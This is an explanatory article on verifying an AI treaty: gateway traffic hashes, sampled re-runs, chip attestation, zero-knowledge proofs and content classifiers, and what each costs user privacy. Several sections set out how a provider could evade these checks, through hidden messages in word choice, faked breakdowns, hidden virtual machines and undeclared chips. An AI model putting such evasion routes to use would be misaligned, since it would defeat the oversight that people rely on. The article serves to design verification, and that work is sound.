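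If one side alone chose the random values for the packet fields, it could hide a message in them, so the two sides choose them together. Each side's machine picks a number and hands over a hash of it. Once both have done so, they reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side chose at random. The machines prepare these values in bulk so that no packet has to wait for them.

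Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the logic of a device like this could be simple enough for people to inspect physically if it only collects evidence and leaves the harder analysis to separate computers.

### From a hash to a verdict

To answer a challenge, the provider has to know which conversations went into each hash. Suppose two answers of 120 and 70 tokens leave one after the other, with one token per packet. The first hash of 150 packets covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The provider records which answers the hash covers, and if the verifier picks that hash, the provider sends both prompts and both answers to the facility. Machines there rebuild the 150 packets exactly and hash them. If the hashes match, the provider has supplied the true traffic, and a re-run can test whether the declared model produced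 it.

Grouping more packets under each hash leaves the verifier with fewer hashes to store but gives the facility more to recompute when challenged. A single hash for a whole month would take up almost no space, but the facility would have to repeat a month's work to answer a challenge.

The designers also want the checks to show that the data centre did no undeclared work. They argue that a provider whose declared work passes every check would not have had enough spare computing power for much hidden work. This holds only if the declared work keeps the chips busy. If it fills only half their time, the provider could train a forbidden model in the other half, so the verifier also needs to measure the chips' total activity.

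### How many hashes to pick

Let p be the share of records that the provider has misreported and k the number that the verifier picks at random. Each pick misses the false records with probability 1 − p, so all k picks miss them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

In the designers' example, the provider has misreported 0.1% of its records and the verifier checks 3,200. The chance that none of the checked records is misreported is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the chance of detection is about 96%. The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so a data centre ten times as large would need no more checks. The table shows the chance of detection with the same sample when a smaller share of records is misreported.

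| Share of records misreported | Chance of detection in one day | Chance over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 27% | Almost 100% |
| 0.001% | 3% | 62% |

This would be enough to catch a provider that routinely served the wrong model. Smuggling out a model would be harder to catch. The designers' example data centre has 100,000 chips and sends out at most about 3.5 petabytes a day. A stolen or secretly trained model of one terabyte would be only 0.03% of that, so if the provider disguised it as ordinary answers, 3,200 checks would find it with a probability of about 60%. Spreading the transfer over a month would not change this much, because there would be fewer false packets each day but more days of checks. To reach 95%, the verifier would need about 10,400 checks a day. No practical number of checks would find one forbidden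 conversation among billions.

### How many people's conversations the facility would receive

In the designers' example, each hash covers parts of two answers, so the 3,200 challenges would bring about 6,400 conversations a day into the facility. At full speed the model data centre produces 17 trillion tokens a day. If answers averaged 1,000 tokens, that would be 17 billion answers, and the facility would receive one in 2.7 million of them. For a provider with a billion requests a day, the share would be one in 156,000.

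These figures depend on each answer's packets staying together. A chatbot sends each token as soon as it is ready, so packets from thousands of users mix on the same fibre. A group of 150 consecutive packets could contain one token from each of 150 answers, and the provider would have to supply all 150 conversations to explain one hash. The table compares the two cases for the provider with a billion requests a day.

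| Contents of each hash | Conversations per day | Share of requests | Chance per year for a user who makes ten requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of two answers | 6,400 | 1 in 156,000 | 2% |
| One token from each of 150 answers | 480,000 | 1 in 2,100 | 83% |

The design does not specify how packets are grouped, so a treaty could require the device to sort them by conversation before hashing. This would take more memory but greatly reduce the number of people affected.

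Repeating a sampled request would also require the earlier messages from the same chat, and some models might require more. Baker and colleagues warn that in certain mixture-of-experts models, the part of the network that handles a request depends on what else is in the batch. To repeat such a request exactly, the facility would need the text of every user whose requests were in that batch.

### What the hashes themselves give away

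A verifier can test guesses against a hash. If each hash covered one packet with one token, the verifier could hash every possible packet in advance and look up the contents, because a model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens. Guessing gets harder when each hash covers more tokens. Specialised chips of the kind that mine Bitcoin can compute about 200 trillion hashes a second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ a month, which is enough to try every sequence of three tokens and about a third of the sequences of four. Real sentences are more predictable, so the verifier could guess longer sequences. If only 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each step, a month of guessing would cover sequences of almost seven tokens.

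To make guessing harder, the designers propose putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing about 100 packets together. They also point out that the packets contain details such as timestamps, which a guesser would not know, although future formats might leave these out. But a long text can still be easy to guess. For example, a verifier might have a hospital's standard letter and know that a particular patient goes there, so that only the date and which of 1,000 diagnoses applies are unknown. That leaves 365,000 possible letters for a given year, and one of those chips could hash them all in far less than a second. Hashing many packets together would help only if the other packets were unpredictable, and it might include more people's conversations in each challenge.

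Adding a secret random value to each group before hashing avoids both problems. If the value is 256 bits long, the verifier could not confirm even a correct guess at the text. The provider would have to generate the value, feed it into the hashing processor and store it with the text, because the facility would need it to reproduce the hash.

The timing and volume of traffic would still be visible. A verifier who records when each hash arrives can count the packets leaving the data centre each minute, and might learn when a new product became popular or a big customer left. The provider could fill quiet periods with dummy packets, whose hashes it could easily explain if challenged. However, the verifier needs to know how much traffic is real to judge how busy the declared work kept the chips. One compromise would be to allow dummy packets and let the facility report only a daily total of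 real tokens.

### Who keeps the text, and for how long

The provider must be able to answer a challenge to any hash, so it must store everything the device hashed for as long as the treaty requires. Without the random values and the exact text, it could not prove that it had complied.

A year of answers from the model data centre would take up at most 1,260 petabytes. That would fit on 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site. Most of the data is the 200 bytes of packaging around each token, so a provider could make the archive many times smaller by leaving out the packaging and rebuilding it when needed. Some drives always fail, though, and if inspectors excused 0.1% of records as lost, a cheating provider could hide 0.1% of its work among them. Inspectors would probably insist on backups, which would create more copies of private text such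 as the cardiologist's letter.

The real cost is the risk of leaks, even apart from whether long storage is lawful. In an appendix on sensitive data, Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce it, which a treaty could combine:

- **Exempt small users.** People and firms with little data could simply state that their use complied, after identity checks on a sample of them. A large violation would then need an impractical number of accomplices. But a small customer might not notice that a somewhat smaller model had answered, so the accounts of computing would be less exact.
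- **Let customers keep their own logs.** This suits large organisations, and it might work for the hospitals that now have zero data retention. The hospital would hold the letters and submit one if the verifier picked it.
- **Store for a short time.** A few days might be enough if the checks find no discrepancies.
- **Store securely and locally.** The provider could encrypt the text and keep it in the customer's own country.
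- **Store only a sample.** The verifier would pick from the hashes without seeing the text, and the provider would keep only the matching records.

Storing only a sample of records protects the most people, but the reliability of the check depends on how the sample is chosen. If a fixed rule selected every record whose hash fell within a certain range, a provider could keep altering one pixel in an attached image until the hash fell outside that range. If the verifier picked records while the model was still answering, the provider could see which ones and adjust its behaviour. The verifier can more safely choose after the hashes have arrived, but the provider must then keep the full archive until the choice is made.

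Encryption would make the deletion more reliable. The provider could encrypt each day's text under a different key and destroy the key when the storage period ended. Destroying a key, which can be as short as 32 bytes, is much easier than wiping thousands of drives and also makes every backup unreadable. But nobody can prove that they have kept no copy of a key. A treaty could split each key between the provider and an independent trustee, so that neither could read the archive alone and the trustee could destroy its half on schedule. This would not help if the provider secretly kept another copy of the text.

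Destroying the keys also limits later checks. Suppose keys last 30 days and an engineer reports after three months that the provider had been running an undeclared model. The verifier could test a document the engineer had saved, but only if the engineer also had the random value and the exact packets. It could not search the old traffic or apply a better test invented since. The treaty would therefore need a way to preserve the text from particular hours as soon as a suspicion arose. It would also have to treat a missing record as a violation before the deadline but not afterwards, or providers would have an incentive to lose records early.

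The parties may disagree about the deadline. Verifiers want to check quickly so that a violation does not continue unnoticed. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect that provers may prefer longer delays, because business or military secrets lose value with time. A longer delay does not help the patient, because it only keeps the letter in storage longer.

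### A data centre that neither side controls

The verifier's software handles users' text only in the sealed facility, and the gateway designers leave that facility's details to others. Harack and colleagues describe one version, which they call a neutral mutually verified data centre. The parties to the agreement would build, maintain and secure it together, preferably in a country not closely aligned with either side. If that country were outside the EU, European users' letters would be subject to the EU's export rules. Having facilities in several countries would make it harder for any one host to extract concessions by threatening a shutdown.

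Both sides would guard the building, and in normal operation nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. Each would fear that the other side or the host state might storm the site, so each could also reserve the right to wipe or destroy all the memory inside without the other's consent. A provider that expected a bad verdict might use this right to avoid it, so the treaty would have to require the provider to resubmit the same data.

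The facility could operate without any outside connection, with couriers bringing in the encrypted text and delivering the keys separately. Both sides could review the software before it ran, although the verifier could keep some test material secret. Under the gateway proposal, the re-run would use the same type of chip as the provider, and similar devices would watch the chips' connections so that nobody would have to trust the chips.

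Both sides would learn only the verdicts and the hashes, and the machines would then delete the text in a way that both could confirm. Dishonest software could still hide information in the verdicts. If the facility reported 3,200 separate passes and failures a day, the pattern could encode up to 400 bytes, enough for a name and a diagnosis. False failures would quickly make the provider suspicious, but it would be safer to report one verdict for the whole day and name individual records only after a failure. If a human had to settle an unclear case, Harack and colleagues would let that person send out one bit per judgment, but they warn that a person's memory, unlike a computer's, cannot be wiped.

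Harack and colleagues think construction of the facility could plausibly begin immediately, but they say its security problems have no publicly known robust solution. Because it would hold samples from the world's largest AI providers, it would be a prime target for every intelligence service. Harack and colleagues treat whether anyone can build such a facility as decisive for AI verification.

### What could still get out

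The designers list several ways in which a provider could still pass information through their device. The largest is through the choice of words in the answers. If re-runs leave about 0.1 bits per token unexplained, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Rinberg and colleagues estimated more than 200 days, but they assumed far less traffic. Exact re-runs would remove most of this leak.

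A provider could send much less data by faking breakdowns. It could cut off an answer after a chosen number of tokens and blame the hardware. A site of that size would have about 96 genuine failures a day, and the choice of each stopping point could encode up to 13 bits, so the provider could send roughly 150 bytes a day without raising the failure rate. That is too little to steal a model but enough to send the one-line result of a secret experiment.

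The device also doesn't prevent hidden work inside the building or limit what comes in. It only makes it hard to get large results out. The designers want to add similar devices between the chips to record the data that the chips exchange during training.

All of this assumes that data can leave the site only through the device. Data could bypass it through a hidden radio transmitter, signals on the power line, changes in heat or an employee with a storage drive. The verifier would therefore need lasting physical control of the site. According to Harack and colleagues, this means inspecting the hardware, monitoring it with sensors and possibly having an inspector present whenever staff replace a chip. They also doubt that a closed boundary can work for AI systems that use the internet, because each web request could carry information in or out. A provider that sells such systems would have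 to restrict them or accept weaker verification.

### What engineers have built so far

The designers say the device still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Other engineers have built packet-rewriting equipment that works at that speed, and the German stock exchange already timestamps trades precisely with commercial network taps. The designers therefore expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months with one AI server, one gateway device and one checking server. Specialists would then have to try to break it.

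Nobody appears to have built a full prototype by early December 2026. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sketches a complete system that rival states could add to existing data centres, but it is a working draft, and Cankaya asks experts to point out its mistakes. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) described the field in August as a small group of engineers.

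Laboratory work has begun on a complementary method. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, which a verifier could compare with the declared work. Such readings might help to reveal hidden training that the boundary device misses, because training draws current even if no data leaves the building. Harack and colleagues note that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a chip, so a verifier should receive only averages or analyse the detailed readings inside the sealed facility.

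A blogger who writes as David (in Somerville) and claims no expertise concluded on 1 December, in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. On this view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres switch back on.

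## Can chips or mathematical proofs vouch for the model instead?

A re-run needs the patient's exact letter, so the provider has to store it and then send it to a sealed facility that nobody has yet built. Inspectors could skip both steps if they had evidence about the model that did not depend on the text. A chip can supply such evidence through attestation, which means signing a statement of the software it has loaded. Some phones already check these statements before sending private messages to an AI service. A provider could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the inspector verify, without seeing the question, that a particular model produced an answer. These proofs take so much computing that no large provider offers them.

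### How a chip reports what it is running

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip, designed to stop the machine's operator from reading its contents. Early versions had room only for small, specially written programs. Current ones usually protect a whole virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares its hardware with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so an administrator who inspects the memory sees only scrambled data. Nvidia's H100 has a mode that extends this protection to graphics processors, which do most of a model's arithmetic.

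Scrambled memory would not protect the letter if the software inside sent it elsewhere. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post written during a fellowship at MIRI, gives the example of a personal assistant program that runs in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud and calls Anthropic's Claude for its answers. Even if the environment works perfectly, Anthropic receives every prompt. Users therefore need to know which software is running before they can judge whether their text is safe.

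WhatsApp uses attestation for this when it summarises a user's messages on its servers. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that Meta last updated in October 2026, the process works roughly as follows:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system and the start-up settings. Each layer of software then checks the hash of the next one before running it, up to the program that handles the messages.
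2. The phone sends a random number. The virtual machine creates a new pair of encryption keys and gives the processor a fingerprint of the public key and of a bundle that contains the random number.
3. The processor puts these fingerprints into a report with its measurements and signs it. The signing key comes from a secret that the manufacturer, AMD, fused into the chip, and AMD's certificates vouch for it.
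4. The phone checks that the signature leads back to AMD, that the random number is its own and that the firmware is recent enough. It also checks for proof that an outside company, Cloudflare, has logged the software's hashes. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

The random number prevents an operator from replaying an old report. The new key ensures that only this virtual machine can decrypt what the phone sends. Nvidia's chips sign their own reports, and the virtual machine shuts down if the reports do not match Nvidia's reference values.

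A matching hash identifies a program but does not describe what it does. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain that outsiders must be able to rebuild the program from its public source code and get an identical file, and therefore an identical hash. Otherwise they know only that the machine is running some fixed program, not which one. One honest person who rebuilds it and gets a different hash can expose a substitution. But only the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, so everyone else has to trust the manufacturer for those.

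### Private AI services that already work this way

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the company's service for requests too demanding for an iPhone's own chip. The phone encrypts a request only for servers whose software measurements match a public log. The servers have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging, and they delete each request after answering it. Another company's relay hides the phone's internet address, and the equipment that distributes requests has no information about who sent them, so an attacker who broke into one server could not steer a chosen person's requests to it.

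Google and Meta have built services along similar lines, but they differ in how much outsiders can check.

| Service | Hardware | Where the expected hashes come from | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own chips; since 2026 also Nvidia, Intel and Google hardware in Google's data centres | A public log that nobody can edit unnoticed | Software images of every production version |
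| Meta, Private Processing for WhatsApp | AMD and Nvidia | A log run by Cloudflare | Programs, which Meta releases to eligible researchers; not the models or system prompts |
| Google, Private AI Compute | AMD and Google's own AI chips | Google's internal reference values | Published hashes of programs, and audits by outside firms |

The entries for Google come from its *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), in which the company said it planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence themselves.

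Attestation protects text only while it stays inside the protected environment. If WhatsApp's assistant needs recent information, the model writes a search query and sends it in readable form through Meta's ordinary servers to a search company. Meta limits these queries to 100 characters each and five per prompt, and does not link them to the user's identity, but 100 characters would be enough to name the patient's two medicines. Users can switch the searches off.

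These services also keep no data for a re-run. WhatsApp's servers keep no conversation history, so the phone resends the earlier messages with each new request. If a treaty made such a provider keep all its prompts for inspection, it would remove the privacy that users chose the service for.

The business services that handle most professional work do not offer this protection. Ansari found that none of the four providers in the study of inference monitoring runs its main model service inside an attested environment that customers can check. Google and Amazon already sell the necessary infrastructure separately, so Ansari attributes this to the providers' product decisions rather than missing technology, and thinks they could comply with a legal requirement in two to three years.

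### What an inspector could learn from the same report

A treaty inspector could ask a server for the same kind of report as the phone does. Suppose the parties have approved a model, a filter that screens requests for dangerous content, and a program that passes every request through the filter to the model, and have recorded the hashes of all three. Each server has to produce a fresh report whenever the inspector asks. If the hashes match, the inspector knows, without seeing the cardiologist's letter, that the server has loaded the approved model and its safeguards.

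Meta's system already provides some of what inspectors would need. The company keeps its models secret but logs hashes of them and of the thresholds for its integrity checks. An outsider can tell that a threshold has changed, but not what it has changed to. Inspectors would also need a list of approved hashes that the company did not control. At present, each company approves its own software.

Gloria Z suggests that the attested program could also record the computing used for each request and regularly add a summary to a log that nobody could alter unnoticed. Outsiders could use the same method to check whether a government was misusing an AI system for surveillance.

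Most of the inspectors' work would be reviewing software, because a hash proves only that the server runs the program they reviewed. Meta releases a new base image for its virtual machines every week, so inspectors would have to examine 52 versions a year from this one service or let the company run code they had not yet reviewed. Providers also treat parts of their inference software as trade secrets.

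Trask and colleagues ran a pilot with a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. MLCommons, an industry consortium, wanted to keep its test questions private from Google, and Google wanted to keep the model private. Both sides checked the attestation of an H100 server in Google's cloud before sending in their secrets, and the evaluators received only overall scores. The paper also describes how one side could hide part of its code. The environment lets the hidden part call only functions from an agreed list, and none of those functions can send data out. Treaty testers could use the same arrangement to run secret safety tests on a declared model without using any text from users. Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 figure of less than 5% for the extra computing that the protection requires.

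The report covers a server but does not by itself show that the patient's answer came from it. To show that, the environment would have to sign a certificate for each answer, linking it to the prompt, the model and the software. No provider offers such certificates, and Ansari thinks they need more research. The closest existing products are the signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to their models' reasoning so that their own systems can recognise it when a customer sends it back.

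### Whom the inspectors would have to trust

When a company uses attestation to reassure customers, the operator and the chip maker would usually have to collude to deceive them. That is a reasonable safeguard for a hospital renting computers from a cloud company. Under a treaty, though, the inspected party may be a state, which could order the chip maker to collude.

The chip makers' keys are the most serious problem for Gloria Z. Anyone who holds a chip's secret, or can certify a new key as genuine, can sign a report for any software without owning the chip. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all based in Santa Clara, California. A Chinese inspector would have to assume that the US government had not obtained a signing key before relying on a perfect report from an American data centre. An American inspector would have the same doubt about a Chinese chip.

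Apple faced a milder version of this criticism. Trail of Bits, a security company, argued in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gave users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". For its new servers in Google's data centres, Apple promises in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that every component that could leak user data if compromised will have signatures that trace back to at least two independent vendors. A treaty could adopt the idea, but the vendors would have to be independent of each government as well as of each other. The hardware suppliers Apple names there (Nvidia, Intel and Google) are all American.

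One solution would be to build the security parts of chips from published designs that both sides could examine. Several projects, such as OpenTitan, already produce such designs, and Google has used some in its Chromebooks. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the factory had built the published design. Baker and colleagues list scanning a finished chip and comparing its layout with the design as an open research problem. They think security features built into chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any verification method, but that states may have to replace chips with inadequate security.

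The prover also has the machines in its own building. Chip makers designed these environments mainly to resist hostile software, such as programs run by an administrator, and Meta notes that data in the H100's main memory and on the links between several H100s is not encrypted. Meta relies on the speed of those connections, the packaging of the chip and the guards at its data centres to deter spying, but a state that wanted to cheat would employ the guards itself. Apple photographs the components of its servers in high resolution before sealing them and has an outside observer monitor the checks on arrival. Treaty inspectors could demand something similar, but they would have to keep it up for years, against a far more capable opponent.

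Researchers have published many attacks that broke such environments, including some on the kind of virtual machine that private AI services use. AMD regularly patches flaws in its firmware, so a phone should refuse servers that run outdated versions. Patches help less against attacks that require physical access. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concluded in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications but still adds a useful layer of defence.

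Even sound hardware can sign a misleading report if the measurement leaves something out. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them high-severity. Some would have let an insider change settings that affected the software but were not part of the measurement, so a compromised server would still have produced a valid report. Another would have let someone reuse a server's report indefinitely after compromising that server once. Before the launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

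A treaty would face the same difficulty with the model file. Gloria Z warns that two quite different models could share one hash if the hashing method is careless, for example if it checks the weights before the software compresses them.

Audits also have limits. The security firm NCC Group (2025) examined WhatsApp's service and found no way around the restrictions on how Meta could use the data, but it said the guarantees depended on AMD and Nvidia technologies with "imperfect track records". Ten of its consultants spent 100 person-days on Google's service, but the review did not cover the AMD-based platform underneath (NCC Group, 2025).

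No hardware will be impossible to tamper with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a treaty needs tampering to leave traces, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods are meant to ensure for nuclear material. By that standard, attestation would still be useful, provided inspectors could examine a random sample of the chips.

### One per cent of 10,000 chips

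A prover could also leave attestation intact and do the forbidden work on the same server. The software that creates virtual machines can start a second one with a different model and no safeguards. Because the technology is designed to isolate virtual machines from each other, the attested one cannot detect the second, and every report the inspector receives may be true while the forbidden work continues.

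Gloria Z illustrates the problem with a data centre of 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose its declarations fail to account for 1% of its computing, the equivalent of 100 chips:

100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The operator could therefore complete a training run at the MIRI draft's strict limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under four months (the post rounds this to about 100 days). The same 100 chips would reach 10²³ FLOP, the draft's limit for further training of an existing model, in less than twelve days.

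To stop an operator from reaching 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, inspectors could leave at most 0.3% of this data centre's chips, or about 32, unexplained. In a data centre ten times as large, the limit would be 0.03%. Repairs and idle periods alone could exceed that, so a prover would often have an innocent explanation.

Treaty parties could require every chip, including idle ones, to attest, and could check how busy each one was. For example, an inspector could have a chip do a quick calculation on a random part of the declared model's weights. A chip with another program in its memory would have to fetch the weights first and would respond too late. This would make cheating harder, but the operator might fit both in memory or do the hidden work between challenges.

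A reliable meter inside each chip would be better. The H100 already has operation counters, but Ansari notes in the hardware study that engineers designed them for debugging and that operators can access them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that companies would need 18 months to four years to develop purpose-built meters, and another four years to get them into enough data centres.

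Nvidia's protected mode blocks outside access to the counters that track a processor's operations, because detailed counts can reveal the secrets the processor is working on. A treaty meter would therefore have to release only coarse totals signed by the chip, or inspectors would have to rely on power readings and on devices at the edge of the data centre.

### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof does not depend on who made the chip. The provider first gives the inspector a commitment to the model, which is a hash of its weights. For the patient's answer, it then proves that it knows a set of weights W, a prompt x and settings s (including the seed) for which

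model(W, x, s) = y

where W matches the committed model, and x and the answer y match hashes that the inspector already has. The inspector sees the commitment, the hashes and a short proof. The weights, the letter and the answer all stay with the provider.

It may seem odd that anyone could check a calculation without repeating it. Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and a random test can check the result much faster than a computer can produce it. Suppose the provider claims this product:

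| First grid | Second grid | Claimed product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The inspector picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and uses them to collapse each row of the second grid into a single number: 5 × 1 + 6 × 10 = 65 and 7 × 1 + 8 × 10 = 87. Multiplying the first grid by these gives 1 × 65 + 2 × 87 = 239 and 3 × 65 + 4 × 87 = 543. Collapsing the claimed product in the same way also gives 239 and 543, so it passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 553.

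A false result passes the test only if the random numbers happen to cancel out the error, and a provider can't arrange this without predicting them. Multiplying grids with 4,096 rows and columns the ordinary way takes about 69 billion steps, while the test takes about 50 million.

In this simple version the inspector sees all the numbers. In a zero-knowledge system, the provider instead commits to every number cryptographically in advance, then proves that the hidden numbers pass the test. A language model also contains steps other than matrix multiplication, such as exponentials and comparisons, which are awkward to express as equations.

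Proof systems work with whole numbers, but chips round fractions as they go. Either the provider would have to serve customers a whole-number version of the model, or the proof would have to tolerate small differences, as a re-run does.

As with a re-run, a valid proof would not show that the patient received the answer or that the provider did no other work. The inspector would also need to know that the committed model was the approved one. Ansari's study of inference cites research by South and colleagues on proving test results in the same way. A provider might use that method to show that the committed model had passed a safety evaluation.

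### The price of a proof

In 2024 zkLLM, one of the first proof systems for large language models, took 803 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. An H100 chip could process 2,000 tokens through a model of that size in roughly a tenth of a second, so the proof took thousands of times as long as the run itself.

Researchers have tried to reduce the computing overhead, some by proving only selected parts of the calculation and others by combining proofs with trusted execution environments. But in June 2026, Gloria Z still put the slowdown at several orders of magnitude. In September, Ansari wrote that research demonstrations covered only small models and that the overhead for frontier models was orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable. Ansari estimated that proofs were five to ten years from deployment and that attestation, which has an overhead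 of less than 5%, was two to three years away.

A treaty would, however, need proofs for only a sample of answers. Each proof takes 803 seconds, so a provider with a billion requests a day would need more than nine million chips running continuously to prove them all. Proving the 3,200 requests an inspector might pick in a day would take about 30 chips. For a model with a trillion parameters, if proving time grew in proportion to model size, each proof would take 17 hours and the daily sample would need about 2,300 chips. That is about 2% of a data centre with 100,000 chips, which is expensive but conceivable for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe. Re-running the sampled requests instead of proving them might take a few dozen ordinary server processors.

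The extra money would protect privacy because the provider would never have to send the letter anywhere, though it would still have to store it until the inspector had chosen the day's sample. The parties would not need to build a sealed facility for these checks, and most of the difficulties over data exports would disappear because only hashes and proofs would cross the border. The main technical doubt is whether anyone can produce such proofs for a frontier model at all, since memory limits or engineering problems may prevent it even if the budget is sufficient.

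### Encrypted and divided computation

Two related techniques protect the prompt from the provider itself. With fully homomorphic encryption, the patient's phone encrypts the letter, the provider runs the model on the encrypted data, and only the phone can decrypt the answer. With secure multi-party computation, the phone divides the data between two or more companies so that no single one can read it. For example, to double the number 7, the phone could send 12 to one company and −5 to another. Each company doubles its part, and the phone adds the results, 24 and −10, to get 14 without either company seeing the 7.

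Neither technique proves which model ran. The provider could run a cheaper or forbidden model on the encrypted letter, and the answer would still decrypt. In the divided version, the model's owner supplies the weights as its own secret, and the other companies cannot tell which weights they are, so an inspector would also need a proof or attestation. With either technique, the provider would have no readable text and could not supply a sample for a re-run unless the patient cooperated. Gloria Z reports that researchers generally consider trusted execution environments more practical than homomorphic encryption for private AI services.

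### The methods side by side

Attestation and re-runs could support each other. A provider that forged its attestations to serve a forbidden model would still risk failing a re-run. In services that delete everything, the attested program could encrypt a small random sample of requests for the sealed facility and erase the rest, and users could check the sample's size in the published code. A provider that broke into the environment could interfere with the selection, so inspectors would also want a device outside the servers to record what went in and out. The table compares how the methods would work in a treaty, assuming each did what its designers intend.

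| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the prompt? | Only the attested software; neither the operator nor the inspector | The provider, but not the inspector | The provider and the machines in the sealed facility; the inspector gets a verdict |
| Whom must the inspector trust? | The chip makers, and whoever guards the servers | No chip maker; only the cryptography and the proof software | The facility that both sides guard, and the record of the traffic |
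| What does it cost? | Less than 5% extra computing, plus constant software reviews | Thousands of times the original computing in 2024, so at most a sample | Little computing for a sample, but a text archive and a secure building |
| What does it show about the model? | Which model the server loaded; a link to each answer needs certificates that no provider offers | That the committed model produced this answer | That the declared model would produce this answer, apart from rounding |
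| Does it show completeness? | No; other software may run beside it | No | No; it needs a boundary device and a measure of total activity |

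## What if the treaty forbids certain uses, so that content must be checked?

Re-runs, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can show which model answered the patient without anyone judging what the patient asked. A treaty that banned certain uses, such as research into better training methods, would require judging the content. In the published proposals, a program reads that content and reports as little as possible to the other side.

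### A foreign classifier on domestic traffic

Scher and Thiergart outline such a scheme in the appendix to their report. Country X writes a classifier that recognises what the treaty forbids, and country Y runs it on everything that enters or leaves its AI models. For each item, X receives only the label "permitted" or "not permitted", and Y can check that the program sends nothing more. Anything marked "not permitted" can be inspected more closely, for instance by a multinational committee whose computers have no outside connection.

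The cardiologist's letter would therefore stay in Y's data centre unless the classifier flagged it. Scher and Thiergart want to hide from Y how the classifier works and what it decides, because otherwise Y could more easily find wording that gets past it.

They think such a classifier would take one to two years to develop, since AI companies already run similar filters, and that it could use less than 10% as much computing as the models. Making sure that every request went through it would be harder. Even with the model's weights confined to a monitored data centre, the chips might need a mechanism that lets them process a batch only after the classifier has checked it. In another version, an international body approves the classifier, a trusted execution environment signs a statement that the classifier has run, and the chips compute only when they receive that signature. A sealed facility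 could also reclassify a random sample of requests and compare the results with the declared verdicts.

Scher and Thiergart call the later inspection critical because the classifier will make mistakes. They also admit that inspecting flagged text without leaking secrets may be difficult for political and security reasons. This problem grows with the amount of text the classifier flags.

### How many of the flags would be genuine

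Scher and Thiergart give no false-alarm rate, so the figures here are assumptions. A provider handles N = 1 billion conversations a day, of which v = 1,000 break the treaty. The classifier catches a share d = 90% of the violations and wrongly flags a share f of the innocent conversations. The genuine share of all flags is then

(d × v) ÷ (d × v + f × (N − v))

If f, the share of innocent conversations wrongly flagged, is one in 1,000, the classifier flags 900 violations and about a million innocent conversations, so 0.09% of the flags are genuine. The committee would read about 1,100 conversations for every violation it found. So few flags are genuine because there are a million innocent conversations for each violation.

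The table repeats the calculation for better classifiers. It assumes that a reviewer spends five minutes on each conversation and works eight hours a day, and that false alarms are spread randomly across users.

| Innocent conversations wrongly flagged | Flags per day | Genuine share | Reviewers needed | Chance of a false flag per year for a user with ten conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
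| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,900 | 0.09% | 10,400 | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,900 | 0.9% | 1,050 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,900 | 8% | 114 | 4% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,900 | 47% | 20 | 0.4% |

Re-runs would take about 6,400 conversations a day from a provider, whatever its size, into a sealed facility where machines would compare tokens. In content checks, by contrast, people would read conversations that a program had marked as suspicious.

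Scher and Thiergart argue that the classifier can miss most violating queries and still work, because a serious violation would probably take many queries and finding even one would expose it. Suppose a much stricter version catches only 1% of violations but flags only one innocent conversation in ten million. It would still flag about ten of the 1,000 forbidden requests on an average day, and the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The committee would have to read about 110 conversations a day.

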